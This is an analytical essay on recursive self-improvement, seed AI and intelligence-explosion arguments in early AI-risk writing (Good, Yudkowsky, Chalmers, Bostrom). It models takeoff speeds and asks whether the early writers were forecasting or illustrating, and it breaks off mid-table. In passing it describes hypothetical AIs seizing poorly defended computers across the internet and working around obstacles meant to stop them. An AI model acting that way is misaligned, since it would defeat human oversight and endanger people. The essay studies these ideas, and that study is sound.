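# Recursive self-improvement in early writing on AI risk: forecast or illustration

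## Seed AI, recursive self-improvement and the question about them

In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves itself or its successor, and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s. From about 2000 it was central to some of the earliest sustained writing on the risks of advanced AI, above all the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American theorist, and of the Singularity Institute, the non-profit that formed around him. Much of that work concerned "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human and redesign itself until it was far more intelligent than one.

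The most capable AI systems today are large neural networks that companies train on enormous amounts of data, and none of them began as a seed AI. So since about 2021, people in the field have argued over what the early writers meant by giving self-improvement so much space. The forecast reading is that they expected AI to arrive and grow powerful through self-improvement. The illustration reading is that they used it chiefly as one clear example to show that capable AI would far outpace humans.

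The answer matters because some of the same people are still making arguments about AI risk, and their listeners judge those arguments partly by their track record. The rise of deep learning (the method behind today's networks) counts against the early writers' judgement about how AI develops if self-improvement was their forecast. It counts against them much less if self-improvement was an illustration, because an example of how an outcome could be reached still shows that it is possible, even if it is reached another way. In June 2022, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, both of Yudkowsky's institute, defended a version of the illustration reading in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, and a reviewer answered that the institute had actually intended to build a seed AI.

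### The terms

In a mailing-list message of 24 November 1999 headed "Re: AI", Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that he had invented the term "seed AI", and defined it as an AI that "understands its own source code" and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. Such a program redesigns itself to a higher level of intelligence, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create nanotechnology. Two days later, in a message headed "Re: seed AI", Yudkowsky (1999) added that he had published the term more than eight months earlier. The wiki entry *Seed AI* on LessWrong, the forum where much of the later argument took place, adds the conditions that the program works without human intervention and probably begins with minimal intelligence.

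This low starting point separates seed AI from recursive self-improvement in general. Any AI that is good enough at AI research might improve itself, whereas a seed AI is a design for reaching general intelligence in the first place. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI (the Singularity Institute's later name) lists it as one of several paths, alongside imitating the brain with neural networks and approximating a formal model of perfect intelligence. Its particular appeal was that it could learn to be intelligent without people first having to bring it up to human level.

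Plenty of software changes itself without recursively improving itself. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, distinguishes the two. A computer virus that scrambles its own code to escape detection modifies itself but gets no better at anything. A genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects candidate solutions, does improve, but its basic method stays the same and the gains soon shrink. Yampolskiy calls a system recursive only if it "gets better at getting better." In his view, engineering a faster kind of memory qualifies, but buying more memory does not. He knew of no working example in 2015.

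Some definitions require more than this. Yampolskiy described a true case as one that theorists expect to escape diminishing returns, and in LessWrong's wiki entry *Recursive Self-Improvement*, each step yields exponentially more improvement than the last. In a 2014 passage reprinted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom was more cautious, writing only that the process "might continue long enough" to produce an explosion. His wording is better to work with because people disagree about how much each round yields, and a definition shouldn't settle that.

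The term "recursive self-improvement" is also used more loosely now. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, defines it as AI systems helping to train their successors, and lists OpenAI's account of coding agents in its own research under that heading. Yampolskiy used "indirect recursive improvement" for people and programs improving AI together, and kept "direct" for a system that makes all the modifications itself. The early texts are mostly about the direct kind, and readers who know the term from the news of 2026 can easily read the looser sense into them.

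Recursive self-improvement might lead to an intelligence explosion. The phrase comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would cause one. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines it as a hypothetical event in which an AI goes rapidly from relatively modest to superhuman ability. The glossary adds that people usually imagine recursive self-improvement as the cause, which leaves open the possibility of other causes.

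"Takeoff" means the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, and most of the argument has been about how long that takes. A hard takeoff, also called FOOM after the sound effect, takes hours or weeks, while a soft one takes years or decades. Writers define these terms differently. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* uses "hard" for anything from minutes to months, while Bostrom used "fast" for minutes to days. A hard takeoff does not strictly require recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, called it the biggest factor but "nowhere near being the only such factor". One of his other examples was an AI that suddenly gains a great deal of power by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet, with no improvement to its design.

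In a local takeoff, a single project or system pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. The alternative is growth that spreads across the whole economy, which can also be fast. Robin Hanson, an economist who was Yudkowsky's main opponent in 2008, thought AI might make the economy double within months, far faster than at any time in history, but he doubted that one project would outrun everyone else.

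### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler shows how far apart these ideas are. It translates source code into instructions a machine can run, and a good one also rearranges the code so that it runs faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, its makers can run it on its own source code to produce a faster compiler. Running the faster compiler on the same source gains little, because it applies the same optimizations, only more quickly. Yampolskiy illustrates a process of this kind with improvements of perhaps 20 per cent on the first application, 3 per cent on the second, and none after a few more rounds. If those are gains in speed, the first two rounds make the compiler about 24 per cent faster in total, and later rounds add almost nothing.

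The compiler improves when it is applied to itself, but the improved version is no better at finding improvements. It therefore meets only the first half of the definition, and its self-improvement does not lead to an explosion or to a takeoff of any speed.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, compared the self-optimising compiler to a man who buys a single bond. The man earns $100,000 a year, puts $10,000 into a bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. His total earnings after *t* years used to be 100,000*t* and are now 100,500*t*, which is still a straight line, only very slightly steeper. Suppose instead that he holds $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests 80 per cent of every payment. Now the rate at which his holding *y* grows depends on how large it already is:

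dy/dt = 0.8 × 0.05 × y, which gives y = $100,000 × e^(0.04t)

A man who keeps reinvesting the income from his bonds doubles his holding about every 17 years. To distinguish him from someone who bought one bond and spends the rest of his money, Yudkowsky proposed giving the man a windfall and seeing what happens to his later income. The windfall makes no lasting difference to the one who spends it, but someone who habitually reinvests goes on earning more.

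Yudkowsky applied the same test to the chip industry, where engineers use existing computers to design new ones and where some readers thought a recursive process was already under way. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to work on machines from 1998, the industry's eighteen-month doubling time would slip to something like nineteen months, which would make the loop real but weak. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky had said he didn't know the industry from the inside, but he kept to his guess, arguing that Intel would link old machines together and spend a bit more on them.

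Hanson made a more general complaint in the same thread. He pointed out that a loop in which each factor encourages the next need not produce accelerating growth, so knowing that a process is recursive is not enough to predict how it will behave. Yudkowsky accepted that most AIs would not rapidly become more capable. He said that a process with flat output, once fed back into itself, "can bottleneck for a billion years".

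### Small programs and trained networks

Deep learning produces AI by training a large network of simple computing units. A training program adjusts the numbers that connect the units, many billions of them in the biggest systems, until the network does well on its training data. The training program can be fairly short, and the people who write it understand it. But what the network learns is stored in the numbers, which nobody can yet read the way a programmer reads source code.

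Soares and Bensinger describe Yudkowsky's best guess about seed AI as systems that would look "small, clean, and well-understood" compared with what deep learning produces. By their account, the guess seemed sensible around 2003 because deep learning didn't work then and nothing else worked very well, so it was natural to suppose that researchers would have to understand intelligence before they could make progress. Anyone who did understand it could write a compact program and leave the hard work of improvement to the program. Soares and Bensinger insist that this never meant coding everything by hand. Soares entered the field only in 2013 or 2014, however, so his account of the early years is second-hand.

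In a 2001 message, *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky wrote that the second milestone for a seed AI was for all its parts to work together to create "a single choreographed thought", meaning that everyone on the team had worked out in advance exactly how the thought would go and had set up the machinery to produce it. Training a modern neural network involves no corresponding step. LessWrong's entry on recursive self-improvement lists neural networks among the architectures for which self-improvement would be harder, along with Cyc, a long-running project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

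At least one reader saw the difficulty as early as December 2008, when a commenter called luzr responded to *Hard Takeoff*. Luzr suspected that a working AI's code would be small and already well optimised by its human programmers, and that its mind would consist mostly of a vast number of learned coefficients. Such an AI could tidy up its basic algorithms for a limited gain, but it might barely be able to understand or improve its own network, much as a neuroscientist who understands a single neuron is still far from understanding a brain. Luzr allowed that it could still build a better AI, but thought self-improvement might not work.

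A trained network could do AI research and help produce a better network. If the better network is also better at the research, that is recursive self-improvement by the definition at the start. But a trained network does not resemble a seed AI, a compact program that its makers understand and that grows by rewriting itself. The success of deep learning is therefore strong evidence about how capable AI first arrives, but much weaker evidence about what such AI does next. How much it counts against the early writers depends on which of these they were making claims about, and how confidently.

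### People and texts

Good (1916–2009) was a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing during the war and on early computers. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made "the singularity" a popular name for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Yudkowsky has written on the subject since the 1990s. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) dates from 2000 and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and brought these arguments to a much wider readership. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, inherited from Hanson what Scott Alexander called "the gradualist torch" in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Soares later became the head of MIRI.

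The main texts, by date:

- 1965: Good, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Yampolskiy, among others, dates it to 1966.
- 1993: Vinge, "The Coming Technological Singularity".
- 2001: Yudkowsky, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, on the design of such a program, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, on how to make its goals benevolent.
- 2002: Yudkowsky, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, his theory of what a general intelligence consists of.
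- 2008: Yudkowsky, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", which he had drafted by about 2006.
- 2008: Yudkowsky and Hanson's exchange of blog posts, mostly from November and December. MIRI published it in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.
- 2010: David Chalmers, "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", a philosopher's reconstruction of Good's argument.
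- 2013: Yudkowsky, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, on the returns a mind gets from reinvesting its intelligence in itself.
- 2014: Bostrom, *Superintelligence*.
- 2018: Christiano, "Takeoff Speeds".
- 2021: Yudkowsky's published conversations with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who pressed him on why he had spent so much time on self-improvement.
- 2022: Soares and Bensinger's reply to that criticism.
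- 2025: "Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?", from the research group Forethought, which puts the old question to the deep-learning systems that now exist.

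## The argument from self-improving machines, premise by premise

Good fitted the original argument into three sentences of a 1965 paper, which History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design even better ones, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Human intelligence would fall far behind, and nobody would need to invent anything again. With its unstated steps written in, the argument runs like this:

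1. Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design a better machine than any human can, including one better than itself.
4. Each better machine can do the same in its turn.
5. So machine intelligence rises explosively and leaves humans far behind.

Step 3 is fairly safe. If humans designed the first machine, it was the best they could do, so a better designer should be able to improve on it, provided a better machine is possible. Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4, because a series of machines can keep improving forever and still level off. The discussion under *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a GPT-4-era LessWrong post, includes a simple example. Suppose ten million copies of GPT-8, each with an IQ of 180, design GPT-9, which has an IQ of 190. GPT-9 then designs a successor with an IQ of 195, and the series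 continues with smaller and smaller gains. Each machine is better than the one before, but there is no explosion because their IQs never pass 200.

Good also assumed a machine already far more intelligent than humans. He explained how such a machine would pull further ahead, but not how people would build one. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) thought this assumption was sufficient but much stronger than necessary, since a far weaker machine might start the process.

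### Chalmers's version

Chalmers started lower in his 2010 paper and took smaller steps. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as a human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument was:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
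3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones. Chalmers had in mind disasters, a lack of desire to continue, and deliberate prevention. His phrase "before long" could mean centuries.

Yudkowsky also set aside deliberate slowing, to keep people from switching between two objections without properly examining either. Someone might say that an explosion doesn't matter because a monitoring regime will prevent it, and then, when asked what happens if the monitoring fails, say that an explosion is impossible anyway.

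Chalmers supported his second premise with the idea of an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that people can keep improving. Having children is not extendible, since parents can't refine the procedure until it yields someone far cleverer than any human. Writing or training a program probably is. If people reach human-level AI by any extendible method, they or their machines can improve the method and go further.

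To support the third premise, Chalmers had to rule out the series that levels off at 200. He used what he called the proportionality thesis, which Yudkowsky quotes in a version from 2012: among systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. If GPT-9 is 10 points better than GPT-8, it can design a successor 10 points better than the one GPT-8 could design, so the steps don't shrink.

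This assumes that intelligence comes in units. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses chess ratings to explain the problem. The Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of a player's strength, so a program that gains the same number of Elo points every year multiplies that measure by the same factor every year. Its progress is linear on one scale and exponential on the other, and nobody has shown that either is the right one. For intelligence in general, there isn't even an agreed quantity to put on a scale. So "an increase of δ" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a measure, and the thesis could be true of one measure and false of another. However, taking logarithms doesn't change whether the quantity levels off or rises without limit.

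### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People have drawn two conclusions from this reasoning. The weak one is that AI will eventually far exceed humans. The strong one is that it will do so quickly and in one place (a hard, local takeoff).

Yudkowsky listed what his own picture of a hard takeoff assumed about an AI. It can make major gains by doing better computer science than the people who built it. It makes them with computing power that it already has or can get quickly, without building chip factories. It can keep reinvesting the gains until it has a huge advantage over humans, and it can turn this advantage into power in the physical world. Premises like these, together with one about rivals, divide between the two conclusions as follows:

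| Premise | Weak conclusion | Strong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| People build AI by a method that they or the AI can extend | needed | needed |
| No disaster, loss of interest or ban stops the work | needed | needed |
| Far better minds than human ones are possible and within reach | needed | needed |
| Each round of self-improvement yields enough to sustain the next | not needed | needed |
| Rounds are short | not needed | needed |
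| Gains in thinking soon become gains in power | not needed | needed |
| The leader's gains don't spread to its rivals | not needed | needed |

As the fourth row shows, the weak conclusion does not depend on self-improvement, because it sets no deadline. If human researchers and their tools go on improving AI at a steady pace for a century, and there is plenty of room above the human level, AI ends up far above it without any feedback loop. A loop that fades out could also be enough, if AI is already far above the human level by then.

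### Counting the improvements

Yudkowsky used the multiplication factor from nuclear physics, *k*, to ask whether a loop of self-improvement would sustain itself. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in this way. For AI, *k* is the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible.

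Suppose an AI starts with one improvement and each leads to *k* more in the following round. The total after *n* rounds is

1 + k + k² + … + k^(n−1) = (k^n − 1)/(k − 1)

for any *k* other than 1. When *k* is exactly 1, each round adds one improvement and the total is *n*. A small difference in *k* has a large effect:

| k | Total after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
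| 0.9 | 6.5 | just under 10 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 16 | about 1,160 | about 138,000 |

If *k* is 0.9, the total number of improvements can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, but if *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 107. The IQ series that levels off at 200 also has a *k* below 1. Its steps are 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, so *k* is 0.5 and the steps add up to 10/(1 − 0.5), or 20 points above the starting 180.

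Yudkowsky described three outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1, perhaps because each linear gain in performance takes exponentially more computing. If an AI invests work *w* in itself and gets back only log(*w*), reinvesting hardly helps. For *w* = 1,000, the natural logarithm is about 6.908. Adding that to the original work and taking the logarithm again gives 6.915, and further rounds make almost no difference. Millions of copies of the famously brilliant mathematician John von Neumann would then accomplish only a little more than one copy.

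In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy over recent decades, and AI speeds up growth without any one system mattering much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest its gains immediately.

He added that he did not mean to argue by analogy with uranium. He pointed out that uranium bricks don't resist when someone inserts a neutron-absorbing rod, whereas an AI that wants to improve would look for a way around an obstacle. The model also assumes that every improvement is equal and that *k* is constant, which is unlikely to be true of any real process.

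### From rounds to rates

The total after fifty rounds doesn't depend on how long a round takes. At a *k* of 1.1, an AI makes its 1,160 improvements in fifty days if a round lasts a day and in fifty years if it lasts a year. To get a claim about speed, one has to bring time in. The usual way is a growth equation, in which the rate of improvement depends on the level of intelligence *I* that the AI has already reached:

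dI/dt = c × I^a

Here *c* sets the pace and the exponent *a* expresses the returns. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that growth is slower than exponential when *a* is below 1 and exponential when *a* equals 1. When *a* is above 1, growth follows a hyperbola, a curve that rises past every finite level by a fixed date.

Suppose that *I* starts at 1 and *c* is 0.1 a year. After ten years, intelligence reaches 2.25 if *a* is ½ and 2.72 if *a* is 1. If *a* is 2, it reaches 10 after nine years and 100 about eleven months later, and the equation has no finite answer at ten years. Yet after five years the three values are 1.56, 1.65 and 2, so someone with an imprecise measure of intelligence would have trouble telling at that point which curve they were on.

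*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says that probably nobody in the field expects a real machine to become infinitely intelligent. The equation has to stop fitting before the date when it predicts infinite intelligence. It could still describe the rise in intelligence well over a wide range, just as exponential growth describes a young population well until food runs short.

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, put the same issue as a ratio:

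rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply the effort. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system itself begins to supply most of it.

After the crossover, his ratio can be written as the growth equation. If effort is proportional to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, *a* is 1 and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance instead rises with the square root of intelligence, *a* falls to ½. If it falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, *a* rises to 2. So the dispute about *a* is largely about whether improving a mind gets harder as the mind gets better, and how quickly.

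### Diminishing returns

The most common objection is that each improvement takes more effort than the last, because people make the easy discoveries first. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* illustrates this with a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year on making its product and $5 million on research into a better process. The new process is 3 per cent more efficient and saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than sixteen years to pay for itself. The company's profits fund research that raises its profits, but this feedback loop can't fund its own growth.

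Some of the evidence Yudkowsky collected supports the objection. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He thought that exponentially greater investment in many fields might be producing roughly constant progress each year. He blamed this mostly on human science working badly with large numbers of people, and argued that a single AI spreading onto more hardware would not necessarily have the same problem. But he acknowledged that the sociology of science was not really his field.

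His main evidence on the other side came from human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as one might expect if each gain in intelligence were far harder to achieve than the last. The human brain is also about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses about a fifth of the body's energy. When a mutation made the brain more efficient, the brain could have shrunk to save energy while keeping the same abilities. Brains grew instead, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy it used. He argued that if blind selection could find such gains, an intelligent designer working on itself should find them much faster.

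One reply is that humans owe their lead over chimpanzees mostly to language and writing, which let knowledge accumulate across generations. A species can only cross that threshold once, so we shouldn't expect an AI to repeat the gain. Yudkowsky accepted that our ancestors had crossed thresholds like this, but found it very hard to believe that such a young species had already crossed all the important ones.

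I think the evolutionary evidence is better at showing that there is room above the human level than at fixing *k* or *a*.

Yudkowsky himself said that the growth of the brain tells us very little about the size of the returns, and the problems that were hard for evolution need not be the ones that are hard for an engineer.

The philosopher David Thorstad developed the objection in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024). He argued that good ideas become harder to find, that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole, and that Chalmers and Bostrom had not given strong enough reasons to expect sustained rapid growth despite these limits.

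Diminishing returns do not settle the matter by themselves, however, because each improvement also adds to the workforce. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows how recent economic models weigh the two effects. Let *I* now stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling it lets the same computers do twice as much research. If the supply of computers is fixed, the exponent becomes

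a = 1 + λ − β

The term β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The term λ, which is at most 1, measures how much extra researchers help when some of them duplicate each other's work. Growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, for example, *a* is 1.2 even though ideas are getting harder to find. If β rises to 0.9, *a* drops to 0.8. The model describes only an explosion in the amount of research labour, so it leaves out whatever an AI might gain by becoming more intelligent.

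### Experiments and hardware

Another objection is that thinking is only part of research. Yudkowsky wrote that doubling the speed at which astronomers think might just make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. Particle physicists likewise have to wait for accelerators. But mathematicians hardly need equipment, and Yudkowsky noticed that most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, which suggests that researchers rather than equipment are the bottleneck in most fields.

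Once researchers think much faster, though, the equipment may become the bottleneck, and building better instruments takes longer than rewriting a program. Yudkowsky granted that this could slow an AI down, but answered that it might work out how proteins fold by thought alone, order custom proteins from existing laboratories, and use them to build its own molecular machinery. That answer depends on a long chain of guesses about biology and engineering. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of most known proteins with good accuracy since the early 2020s, and no such machinery has followed. This is only weak evidence against him, because AlphaFold is not a general intelligence trying to build any, but it shows that predicting protein structures is not enough to produce the machinery.

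AI research has its own bottleneck, the computers on which people train and test new models. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* makes the rough estimate that automating half the tasks in AI research is like doubling the number of researchers, and automating 90 per cent is like having ten times as many. Automating everything might multiply the workforce by a hundred. But the new researchers would have to share much the same supply of chips, so they couldn't test most of their ideas. They might also run short of training data, since training on text written by humans is unlikely to make a model much more capable than humans.

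A commenter who worked at OpenAI replied that labour can partly replace computing. He guessed that if his colleagues had an AI exactly as good as they were but a hundred times faster, the shortage of computing would still let them do their research about ten times as fast. As for data, he pointed out that mathematicians have always learned from each other's proofs, and thought that a large community of AIs could do something similar. These are one insider's guesses, but they illustrate how progress could speed up greatly despite a severe bottleneck.

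### The length of a round

The first nuclear reactor shows how much can depend on timing. Enrico Fermi's team started it in Chicago in December 1942, and Yudkowsky gives its *k* as 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes, or about fourteen doublings. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fragments of split atoms. Without them, *k* would have been below 1 and the reaction would have died out. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough on their own to give a *k* of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, and fourteen doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds.

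So a *k* above 1 is compatible with a process that people can watch and stop. This is why Yudkowsky described his own scenario as "prompt" and stressed that the AI wouldn't have to wait for new chip factories. But he wrote that the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might be months or years, or days or seconds.

Christiano made a related argument in "Takeoff Speeds". He accepted that AI would help build better AI and that this would lead to runaway growth, but denied that the growth had to be sudden. He expected AI that speeds up research slightly to come first, then AI that speeds it up a good deal, and then AI that speeds it up enormously. The world would therefore be changing fast well before the most dramatic stage.

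*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses the point about time mathematically. It defines the generation time as the time one round of self-improvement takes. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but real improvements arrive in steps. Redesigning the software tools around a model might take seconds, developing a better way to train one takes months, and a new chipmaking technology can take decades. If the generation time never drops below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. Each round adds a finite amount, so intelligence cannot become infinite by a fixed date, however large the gains per round.

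A familiar calculation about computer chips shows what an explosion would require. Suppose researchers double the speed of computers every eighteen months, and then the researchers themselves start running on the computers. The next doubling takes nine months, the one after that four and a half, and the total time approaches 36 months. The calculated speed becomes infinite by then because the doubling times shrink towards zero. If they can't shrink below some minimum, the speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time.

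With such a floor, the model allows a less dramatic but still very fast sequence. Progress is exponential at human speed at first, then accelerates as AI takes over the work and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, progress may be exponential again at a much higher rate, until the system approaches some limit and levels off. Society could be in trouble even without the accelerating stage. If AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress.

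### One project or many

Fast growth can happen everywhere at once, as Hanson expected, so the "in one place" half of the strong conclusion needs a further premise. Whether a leader pulls away depends on how easily others can copy it. Yudkowsky illustrated this by comparing economies with species. When he wrote, China was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia by about 3 per cent, partly because China could easily import knowledge that other countries already had. Chimpanzees could not import any of the genetic changes that made our ancestors more intelligent, so they fell further behind.

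AI projects would be like species if they kept their methods secret, or if their designs differed so much that an improvement to one was useless to another. They would be more like countries if they published their results or sold each other improvements. Yudkowsky expected them to be like species, mainly because he expected very high returns. A seven-day lead hardly matters when progress takes years, but it could be decisive if the leader goes from human level to superintelligence in that time. His argument that progress would be concentrated in one place therefore rested largely on his argument that it would be fast. He also admitted that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their makers shared their work, and that this, together with Hanson's arguments, had moved him some way towards the view that projects would be like countries.

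### What each conclusion requires about how AI is built

The weak conclusion depends on much better minds being possible. Yudkowsky pointed out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and that signals travel along them at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He estimated that physics would allow thinking at least a million times faster, so that a year's thought would take about 31 seconds. This argument relies on facts about brains and physics rather than on any particular design, so it applies equally to a seed AI, a trained network or a simulated human brain. It doesn't prove all of the weak conclusion, since a fast mind is not necessarily a deep one, and Yudkowsky said that sped-up humans would not be superintelligences.

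One commenter under *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* took the argument from speed further. He suggested that AIs no cleverer than people could use their speed to develop faster hardware, and that within a few years they would have as much history behind them as an ancient civilisation. He did not expect this to happen, because he thought it absurd to assume that no superintelligence would appear in the meantime. He called the sketch "exploratory engineering, not prediction" and a lower bound on what seemed feasible. A rebuttal would therefore have to show that this route is not feasible, rather than that AI is likely to develop by another.

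The strong conclusion does not strictly require a seed AI either. In 2013 Yudkowsky listed several ways a runaway process might begin. Researchers might find a way for an AI to understand and redesign more of its own thinking, or a mass of self-modifying programs might start the process by chance. Or somebody with money might put an unprecedented amount of computing power behind methods that "don't entirely fail to scale", which is the closest of the three to how companies build AI today. However the process starts, the strong conclusion is about rates. It requires that returns stay high as the AI becomes much more capable, that rounds are short, and that the leader's advantage grows faster than others can copy it. Any of these claims could be wrong even if AI ends up far more intelligent than people.

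## Forecast, plan, safety assumption or illustration: how to tell them apart

An author can set out every premise of the strong conclusion without believing that AI will arrive through recursive self-improvement. Similarly, a locksmith who says burglars could get in through the kitchen window may only mean that the house is easy to break into, and he is still right about that if they use the back door. Writers can use recursive self-improvement in at least four ways: as a forecast, a plan, a safety assumption or an illustration. The success of deep learning counts differently against each.

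### Four uses

In a forecast, the author claims that recursive self-improvement will happen, or probably will. A forecast can be wrong about how it happens as well as whether it happens. Someone who predicted that a seed AI would be the first machine to match humans is wrong if a trained network does so first, even if the network then improves itself.

A plan is an intention to build a self-improving AI. Planners have to think that such an AI is possible, but not that they are likely to succeed, since people start companies and run for office even when their chances are poor. A plan also implies nothing about how other projects will build AI.

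An author who makes a conservative assumption is designing for the hardest case. If the real case turns out to be easier, the author has wasted some effort but hasn't made a false prediction. A critic would have to argue that the preparation takes too much effort, or that some other case is harder.

The locksmith and the commenter who imagined AIs using their speed to develop faster hardware both made lower-bound arguments. In a lower-bound argument, the reason to expect AI to reach at least a certain level is that one sufficient route exists, whether or not AI takes it. An illustration only has to help readers picture the conclusion, so it can still work if some details are wrong, but it gives them less reason to believe the conclusion.

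One author can use recursive self-improvement in several of these ways at once. Someone who expects a self-improving AI to come before any other kind has a motive to build a safe one first. While building it, he should allow for it improving faster than he expects. He may also use self-improvement to explain to a newcomer why AI wouldn't stop at the human level. His using it as an illustration is therefore no evidence that he didn't also forecast it. People who favor the forecast reading and those who favor the illustration reading disagree about which use was the main one, and that is harder to establish than whether he ever made the forecast.

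### Five tests

The best evidence of a forecast is a stated likelihood or date. "AI will probably improve itself overnight" is a forecast, whereas "AI could improve itself overnight" might be a forecast, a plan, a safety assumption or an illustration. "Most likely" is weaker than it sounds, because the most likely of five scenarios may have a probability of only 30 per cent.

The start date of a takeoff and its speed also need separate treatment. In remarks that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky called the length of takeoff "a separate issue" from when it starts, and thought the two had little to do with each other. So an author may forecast a takeoff of hours without giving a date, or be right about the speed despite getting the date wrong.

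Another test is whether the author commits money and work. Building a seed AI is good evidence that the builder thinks one can work. Working on defences against one is weaker evidence, since people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Actions can also be a poor guide to dates. Yudkowsky told Caplan's readers that, judging by his own actions, he seemed to be planning for a range of 8 to 40 years. But he added that he could do very little in under 8 years and would probably have to replan after 40 anyway. His range therefore partly reflected when his work could be useful.

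The audience matters too. A writer who has to convince doubters that AI could far outpace humans may choose self-improvement because it is the clearest example. Readers who already accept this don't need an example, so in writing for them, self-improvement is more likely to be there because the writer expects it or wants to build it.

The amount of writing on self-improvement is weaker evidence of how it was meant. In a December 2004 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky described a bias he struggled with himself, in which the more someone has to argue about a question, the more their attention shifts to it, even if it is the wrong question. Hundreds of pages on the topic might partly reflect what other people kept asking him.

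It also helps if authors explain what would follow if self-improvement did not happen. If they think their conclusion would still hold, self-improvement was only one way of supporting it; otherwise, they were relying on it. An author who had assumed self-improvement only to be conservative could readily accept that it would not happen, because the design problem would then be easier.

Finally, an author who offers other routes to the same conclusion may be making a lower-bound argument, but that depends on whether he ranks them. He can list several routes and still think one is far more likely than the rest.

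### The toll bridge

*Creating Friendly AI* is a good text for these tests because in neighbouring sections Yudkowsky discussed both what designers should assume and what he himself expected. The Singularity Institute released version 1.0 on 15 June 2001. This nearly book-length work is about how to design a "Friendly" AI, one that benefits people and keeps that goal as it rewrites itself.

In section 2.2, Yudkowsky argued that "conservative" means different things to a futurist and to an engineer. Someone estimating the income of a new toll bridge conservatively assumes that half as many people will use it as expected, while the engineer designing it assumes that ten times as many will, mostly in fifteen-ton trucks. If the forecast is 1,000 vehicles a day, the budget assumes 500 and the design assumes 10,000, but neither assumption is a forecast.

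He then listed what each kind of caution implies for AI. Put as answers to questions, his contrasts are:

| Question | Conservative for a futurist | Conservative for a designer of Friendly AI |
|---|---|---|
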